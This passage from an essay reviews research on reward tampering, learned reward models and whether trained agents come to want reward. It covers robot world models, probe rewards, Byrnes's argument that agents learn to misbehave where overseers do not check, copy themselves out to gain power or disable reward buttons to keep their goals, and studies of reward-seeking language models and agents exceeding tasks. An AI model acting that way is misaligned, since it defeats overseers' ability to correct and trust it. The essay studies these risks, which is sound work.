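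An uncertainty penalty would protect against sensor tampering only if the tampering made the model uncertain. A strange object in front of a camera might do so. But if several models have all learned from pictures taken without tampering, they may all classify a good photograph of a diamond as a diamond with high confidence. The estimated error would then be close to zero, and the agent would receive almost no penalty for using the photograph.

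### Minecraft learned from recordings

Learned simulators have improved a great deal since the Doom experiment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. Getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and around 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

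The researchers trained a world model on 2,541 hours of human play. They then added components that predict the player's actions and the reward for each of 20 tasks, using the game's own record of events as the correct answers. Finally, they trained the policy inside the predicted game to earn more predicted reward, while keeping the world model fixed. The reward used in this training is a form of prediction-based reward because the reward component takes the world model's internal activity as input.

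Two parts of the design limit false optimism. Half of the training sequences showed a player accomplishing one of the tasks. The researchers did not train the model's predictions of the game on these sequences at that stage, because that could have led it to predict that tasks usually succeed. They also penalised the policy for moving far from the human behaviour it had first copied. Like an uncertainty penalty, this keeps the agent closer to situations covered by the model's training data.

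The finished Dreamer 4 agent played 1,000 hour-long games in the real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and copied human play made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's learned reward therefore led to real progress. Measuring how far Dreamer 4's model overestimated the agent's success would also require the same policy's scores in the predicted game.

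Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside several learned models of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis, the best of the older models. Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built after the player placed a few blocks. An agent rewarded for finishing a wall in Oasis could have stopped after the first few blocks because the model might have filled in the rest.

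### Robots trained in predicted video

Practising on a real robot is slow and can cause damage, so many researchers now train robot policies in models that generate video of what the robot's actions would do. *WoVR* (2026) calls a systematic mismatch between predicted and real outcomes *hallucination*. In a typical case, the gripper misses a cup in reality but lifts it in the predicted video.

*VLAW* (2026) traces much of this optimism to the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *World Models Dream of Success* that a model trained on only one action from each starting situation can learn what followed without learning what a different action would have done. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six video models trained on expert demonstrations. When the actions differed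 from the experts', every model made larger errors in the robot's movements, and the share of its videos that broke down visually rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

A policy in training keeps producing such unfamiliar actions. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the errors compound along whatever path the policy chooses.

Xu and colleagues measured the optimism directly. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and then carried out each altered sequence to see whether it succeeded. On one set of simulated tasks, a publicly released model scored 79% of the verified failures as successes. Its average score for successes was almost the same as for failures.

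To repair the model, they trained it further on altered sequences, both failed and successful. The table compares the repaired model with one that had the same amount of extra training on the original data. An AUROC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| | Extra training on the original data | Extra training with altered sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Failures scored as successes | 80% | 30% |
| Successes scored as failures | 31% | 38% |
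| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Across repeats of the repair, the share of failures scored as successes ranged from 30% to 43%. On a physical robot arm, the share of failed actions for which the model predicted a picture that looked like success fell from 90% to 33%.

A less optimistic model can still be useless as a source of reward. On another set of tasks, the released model gave low scores to almost everything. It scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored 99.7% of successes as failures.

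Other researchers compare predicted and real success rates for whole policies. *WoVR+* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy, each tested with 120 attempts in the model and 120 on the real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88. These figures show that a model can rank policies well, but the correlation would be perfect even if the model overestimated every success rate by 20 percentage points. *WoVR+* also measured the correlation before training any policy in the model, so its result is weak evidence about policies that have learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

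In *DreamTrue* (2026), the trend line for the baseline model implies a predicted success rate of about 18% for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, and about 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The weakest policies benefit most from the model's errors because they produce the most failed grasps, which the model can wrongly predict as successes. An improved model cut the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1.

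A model may also fail to account for a change in the scene. *WorldFailBench* (2026) includes a test where someone moves the basket the robot has to put things in. The robot's real success rate drops sharply, but a model can still predict high success rates.

Even imperfect models are useful for training. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised a robot's average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *HaWMPO* (2026) accounts for hallucinations during training and reached 63.7% in simulation, 15 points above the starting policy and 6.9 points above an earlier method that also trains in a learned model. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains the world model further on the improved policy's attempts, to correct its errors in the situations that policy now reaches. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested a similar loop for harder tasks.

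Using a learned simulator doesn't by itself make a reward prediction-based. *VLAW* uses a separate model to judge from video whether the robot completed the task in each attempt. If that model also scores predicted video, the reward depends on what the camera would show, so a convincing picture in front of the camera could earn full reward, as in the SmartVault. The tests described here cover bad grips, early releases and moved baskets, but not fake pictures.

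### A learned judge watching a robot

*SOLE-R1* (2026) comes closer to the problem of fooled sensors. A robot learns by trial and error, and its only reward is a vision-language model's estimate of the robot's progress, based on video. The paper compares the model's estimates of success with the robot's actual success.

With general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the main problem was that the robots learned behaviour that raised the judge's estimate of progress without doing the task. The researchers' purpose-built judge usually detected when a task wasn't done, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

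The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit when things only looked right, such as when a gripper was close to its target. A robot could exploit the second error by keeping an object partly hidden, which would be a mild form of sensor tampering. But the judges made these errors on unaltered images, and a robot that could alter its camera would have more ways to cause them.

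### Reading the reward from inside a language model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, read reward from a network's internal activity. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Having a stronger model check every claim with a web search would work, but it is expensive. They used probes instead, in three steps:

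1. Gemma answers a question. One probe marks each checkable claim in the answer, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If that probability is high, Gemma looks at the claim again in a separate context and decides whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. A further probe estimates the probability that the withdrawal or correction has dealt with the problem. The reward is this probability multiplied by two other scores, one for being readable and one for staying on topic.

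The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search throughout would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the inserted corrections, the reduction was 31%, about the same as for the original model with probe monitoring and inserted corrections.

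The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its results on standard tests also barely changed. The evaluation is weaker because the same Gemini set-up supplied the training labels and graded the results, although the researchers also checked many of the grades by hand.

During training, the reward probes measured the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own internal activity. This is similar to scoring the future with the present model, because later changes to the agent don't affect how it is scored.

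Training against an internal readout can make the readout less reliable. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment. The reward probes were just as good at selecting good corrections when applied to the trained model as when applied to the original. They think learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model in this case than evading the probes, but they accept that this might change with more training.

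The experiment is good evidence that a probe can supply a useful reward. It is weaker evidence about sensor tampering, because a web search can settle most factual claims and so provide correct labels even for difficult ones. Someone trying to protect a diamond from a trick that nobody has thought of has no comparable way to get correct labels.

### A built-in cost for predicted states

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent whose motivation would come from predicted states of the world in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward:

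*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

Here *s* is the agent's representation of the world, either as it is now or as the agent predicts it will be. The *intrinsic cost*, *IC*, is a rule that the designers build in and training can't change. It might be high when a robot is damaged or short of power, and low when people nearby are happy. The *trainable critic*, *TC*, learns to predict later intrinsic costs, so it acts as a value function. To plan, the agent imagines a series of actions, uses its world model to predict the resulting states, adds up their costs, and adjusts the actions to make the total as low as it can.

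Fixing the intrinsic cost is meant to keep the agent's basic drives from drifting, and it would rule out some kinds of reward-function tampering. But the fixed rule takes a learned representation as input, so the designers would face Hibbard's problem of specifying a goal, such as having happy people nearby, before the model exists.

LeCun presented the design as a direction for research, not as a working system. Meta's V-JEPA 2, published in 2025, tested one part of it, planning with a learned world model. The system chose a robot arm's movements by comparing the predicted result of each one with a picture of the goal. A person supplied that picture, so the experiment did not test a built-in cost for anything like human happiness.

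Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun's paper leaves a technical problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a capable agent reliably care about people. Byrnes accepts the use of learned predictions, and his own hypothesis about the brain similarly has an innate rule that takes them as part of its input, but the difficulty is deciding what the rule should contain. For example, if the rule responds to whatever the model represents when people smile, an agent might lower its cost by making people happier, by pressing them to smile, or by surrounding itself with videos of smiling faces.

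## Does a trained agent end up wanting its reward?

Training on reward can produce an agent that wants reward, or one that wants whatever tended to come before reward, such as clean floors. Here, an agent "wants" something if it scores a plan higher when it expects the plan to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. Most of the formal work on tampering doesn't address which kind of agent training produces, because Ring and Orseau, and Everitt and colleagues, start with agents designed to maximise reward.

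A robot that wants clean floors has no use for a photograph over its camera, even if the photograph would bring it full reward.

### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent doesn't generally try to get reward. He was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. After each attempt, the training program uses the reward to make the computations behind that attempt more or less likely in similar situations, which doesn't require the agent to represent the reward.

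Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but its training has never reinforced making plans to get the button pressed. If the robot pressed the button itself, that would also train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish, so a robot that wants the rubbish collected has a reason not to.

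Turner makes the same point about addictive drugs. One textbook method stores a value for every situation in a table and passes high values back to the situations that lead to them. If a drug worth 1,000 is 300 steps away, a discount factor of 0.99 per step makes it worth about 49 now, so the agent pursues it over a nearby pleasure worth 10. A person has no such table, and if she has never taken the drug, she has no learned craving for it. Like Hibbard with methamphetamine, she can refuse it because she foresees the effects of addiction.

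One reply is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that it also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching the one red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

This answer is weaker when the agent can tamper during training, because it can then get reward without doing the task. The tomato-watering agents learned to stand at the bucket, and they probably had no concept of reward. Tampering can therefore become a habit in an agent that doesn't want reward. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing the button would do.

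Critics think he overstated the case, and one argued that his argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. Part of the dispute is about words. A training algorithm can push behaviour towards higher reward while the agent it produces is trying to do something else.

### Which thoughts get the credit

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent that has a world model and a learned value function but can't use the true reward function to evaluate an imagined future. It learns what is rewarding only by receiving rewards, much as someone may have to rewatch a film to find out whether she still enjoys it. When it plans, it uses the value function to evaluate the futures it imagines.

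What the agent wants therefore depends on *credit assignment*, the process that determines which of its thoughts or actions to reinforce. Byrnes suggests that when the reward differs from the value function's prediction, this process simply changes the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. It doesn't draw on any understanding of the world, so it can credit the wrong thing.

Byrnes gives two reasons why the concept of reward may get little credit. First, if credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before the surprise, the reward signal itself arrives too late. Second, once one concept predicts a reward accurately, the reward is no longer surprising, so a later concept can't gain value from it. Psychologists call this *blocking*.

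Suppose a child gets a reward of 1 from each piece of candy, and each piece moves her estimate of candy's value a tenth of the way towards that reward. After 44 pieces, the thought of eating candy has a value of 0.99. Years later, she learns that candy also causes a certain signal in her brain. Candy still brings a reward of 1, so her estimate is off by only 0.01, and the thought of the signal gains almost no value. If she had to choose, she would take candy without the signal over the signal without candy. If she had thought of both from the start, each might have ended up with a value of about 0.5.

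Blocking doesn't help when an agent fails to predict a reward. If she expects a reward of 1 from a drug and gets 5, the prediction error is 4, and whatever she was thinking about gains value, possibly including the thought that the drug stimulates her reward system. Foreseeing addiction therefore protects her most before she takes the first dose.

Byrnes also mentions that an agent may be biased towards crediting simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas. This would make it less likely to want "reward", but it might also make a robot want a clean-looking image more than a clean floor.

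### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes says an agent has a *weak wireheading drive* if it wants more reward, other things being equal, and a *strong wireheading drive* if it wants more reward and cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, though he cautions that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal.

Even a weak desire for reward can lead to tampering if the intended task takes enough effort. Suppose a robot values a clean floor at 1 and reward itself at 0.2. Mopping brings both, for a total of 1.2, while taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera brings only the 0.2. The robot mops if the effort subtracts 0.5 from the value of mopping, but it uses the photograph if the effort subtracts 1.1, because mopping is then worth only 0.1.

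Byrnes suggests that designers might find the concept of reward in the agent's world model and fix its value at neutral. They would first need a reliable way to find that concept, which is the same difficulty they face with the diamond.

An agent that doesn't want reward may still interfere with the reward system to keep its goals from being changed. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain gradually made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. Similarly, a robot that wants clean floors and understands its own training might disable the reward button so that people can't change what it wants. Byrnes expects a capable agent to resist such changes by default, unless it has come to approve of the process that makes them.

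A reader of his essay pointed out that the formal analyses can still apply to planners designed to maximise reward. LeCun's proposed agent is close to such a planner, because it applies its built-in cost rule directly to imagined states. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument could also apply to an agent that keeps revising its idea of success to fit the rewards it receives.

### Learning not to get caught

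In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that under most reward functions, a sufficiently capable agent will eventually learn to behave well only when it might get caught. He calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores and human ratings of a chatbot's answers are both examples.

Suppose a supervisor takes 10 points from a robot whenever she catches it hiding dirt under a rug. If she misses the dirt, the robot gets 1 point for a clean room. She checks the nine rooms on the ground floor but never the attic. A value function that treats all hidden dirt alike predicts the average, 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9. One that distinguishes the attic from the other rooms predicts +1 for the attic and −10 for the rest, which is always correct. Training favours the more accurate prediction, so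 the robot learns to hide dirt in the attic.

Byrnes doesn't expect a preference for simple rules to prevent this. He points out that a game-playing program can learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue, which is the same kind of exception.

Byrnes also doubts that staged temptations, known as honeypots, would remove an agent's desire to break rules. A prisoner who has been caught and punished several times learns which escapes fail, but he will still walk out if a riot leaves the guards dead and the gate open. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check on an agent, but not as the main way to give it good motives.

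He thinks that if the agent were certain of getting away with it, it would want to send a copy of itself out of the laboratory to gather money and power, because a well-resourced ally would help with almost any goal. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy.

In the discussion of the post, one commenter argued that secretly seeking power is rewarded only if it succeeds within the period that the rewards cover. That period is short today, so he thought Byrnes should conclude that scheming might happen, not that it will. Byrnes replied that people plan far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Another reader expected the period to grow to a year or more as companies train AI systems for longer tasks.

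The first commenter also objected to the assumption that overseers must be perfect, arguing that AI monitors only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes rewrote part of his essay in response, and now accepts that monitors might stop an equally capable agent from drifting very far. He still thinks the monitors' mistakes would teach the agent to avoid getting caught.

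The robot example suggests that whether the robot can predict which violations the supervisor will miss matters more than how many she misses. If she checked nine rooms in ten at random, the robot could not learn that a particular room, such as the attic, goes unchecked, and hiding dirt would have an expected value of −8.9 in every room. Byrnes's argument is strongest for agents that understand their overseers well.

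Current chatbots are a counterexample, since companies train them on human ratings and they don't seem to be plotting to seize power. Byrnes replies that they get most of their abilities from learning to predict text, and that training on ratings is too weak to produce a capable schemer. He worries more about heavier reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Models trained this way have already lied and cheated, though he considers their obvious lies a different and easier problem.

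### Would it help to reward thoughts?

In Byrnes's account of the brain, thought assessors allow rewards to depend on what a person is thinking, and he thinks much of human morality depends on such rewards. A woman who considers taking money from an unlocked till may feel bad at the idea, even if nobody could find out. Because the penalty comes with the thought, she doesn't learn that stealing is fine when nobody is looking.

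Only some prediction-based rewards depend on the trained agent's internal state. If a separate model watches the robot and estimates whether the floor is clean, the reward depends on what that model can see, and the robot may learn to hide dirt from it. Prasad and colleagues' probes read internal activity, but in a frozen copy of Gemma, so that reward also depends only on what the trained model writes. By contrast, a reward computed from the robot's own belief state would fall if the robot hid dirt in the attic, because that belief state would include the hidden dirt.

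A reward can depend on the agent's thoughts and still be unsafe. Byrnes gives the example of curiosity, which in many systems means a reward for encountering something new or hard to predict. This reward isn't behaviourist, because it depends on what the agent has already learned, but he says it makes alignment harder. His pessimistic argument applies to it as well. He concedes that he hasn't explained in detail how the argument would fail for a better non-behaviourist reward, and calls this the main unsatisfying aspect of the 2025 essay.

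Another commenter suggested that an agent could learn to produce whatever internal pattern the reward function counts as sincerity while pursuing a different plan. Byrnes partly agreed. The experiments in which optimisation defeated a probe suggest that this is a practical problem. The commenter still thought that rewarding thoughts would be better than rewarding behaviour alone.

### Telling reward-seeking from habit

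The term "reward hacking" often covers both a habit and a motive. A coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program gets reward without solving the problem. It may do this because training reinforced that trick, or because it is looking for whatever the grader will accept.

Turner's test for a *reward optimiser* is whether the agent reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Another test is whether the agent changes its behaviour when told about a new flaw in the grader. The table applies both tests to three imaginary office robots, each of which could have earned high reward in training.

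| What the robot learned | It reads that the scorer now favours the smell of lavender | It must choose between a clean floor without reward and reward with a dirty floor |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of taping up photographs | Keeps taping up photographs | Has no consistent preference |
| To want clean floors | Keeps mopping | Chooses the clean floor |
| To want reward | Sprays lavender | Chooses the reward |

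Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also classes fixed tricks as reward hacking, not reward-seeking. It adds that an agent might want something close to reward. For example, it might want the company to deploy it, and give up reward now to make that more likely.

### Evidence from current models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic used the new-flaw test on a language model that they had deliberately trained to please its graders. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 flaws in reward models, the learned models that score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor.

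The researchers first trained Claude on made-up documents that described all 52 flaws as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five much more often, although this stage of training never rewarded this.

In a further test, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a new flaw in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with unnecessary blocks of code. It then answered a question about a different article. Marks and colleagues compared how often it exploited the new flaw with how often it catered to similar preferences attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians. The difference was close to zero before the reward-based stage of training and grew during it. The model had therefore learned, beyond 47 specific habits, a general aim of doing what it believed reward models would score highly.

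The model showed much less of this behaviour when the researchers left out the made-up documents, so its beliefs about the graders mattered. The experiment shows that a model can acquire such an aim, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers set out to instil it. It also doesn't show that the model valued the reward number itself.

Turner has since accepted that language models weaken one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would develop other aims before it learned about reward. But language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. This corresponds to the case in the candy example where the reinforcement is split between the two concepts.

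He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimiser unless someone instructs or trains it to be one. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to edit its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that Claude had no strong urge to edit the function, but Claude could have been seeking reward in other ways.

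Some models reason about reward even though no one set out to teach them to. Researchers who examined OpenAI's o3 model before its safety training found extensive reasoning about reward and about what the tests were really for. One of the researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A sentence such as "this will get a high reward" could also be a loose way of saying that an answer is good.

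*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when reasoning about the grader should spread. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those that use such reasoning and those that rely on task-specific habits. Training makes the more successful kind more common, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, and success on one strengthens reasoning about the grader by 1 unit on that task and by 0.1 on each of the others. One round of success on every task strengthens it by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 units per task, while a habit that doesn't carry over gains only 1. In the simulations, more varied training could make reward-seeking dominate even if it was rare at first, provided it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the habits did. It is only a hypothesis that real training works this way. The model also assumes that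 getting better at a task by habit doesn't help an agent that reasons about the grader, an assumption the essay calls probably unrealistic.

Evidence from agents at work is harder to interpret. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents which had gone far outside their assigned tasks in a security evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the automated scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. This could be reward-seeking, but the agents could also have wanted to pass the test for some other reason. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, which it describes as often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate which motives lead to serious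 misbehaviour and how training produces them.

Redwood Research suggests a more direct check called an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated computer system, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. But the model may not believe the offer, and training it on the results may teach it to distrust such offers. A refusal also doesn't show that the model's motives are good, because a model that wants to be deployed would turn the offer down too.
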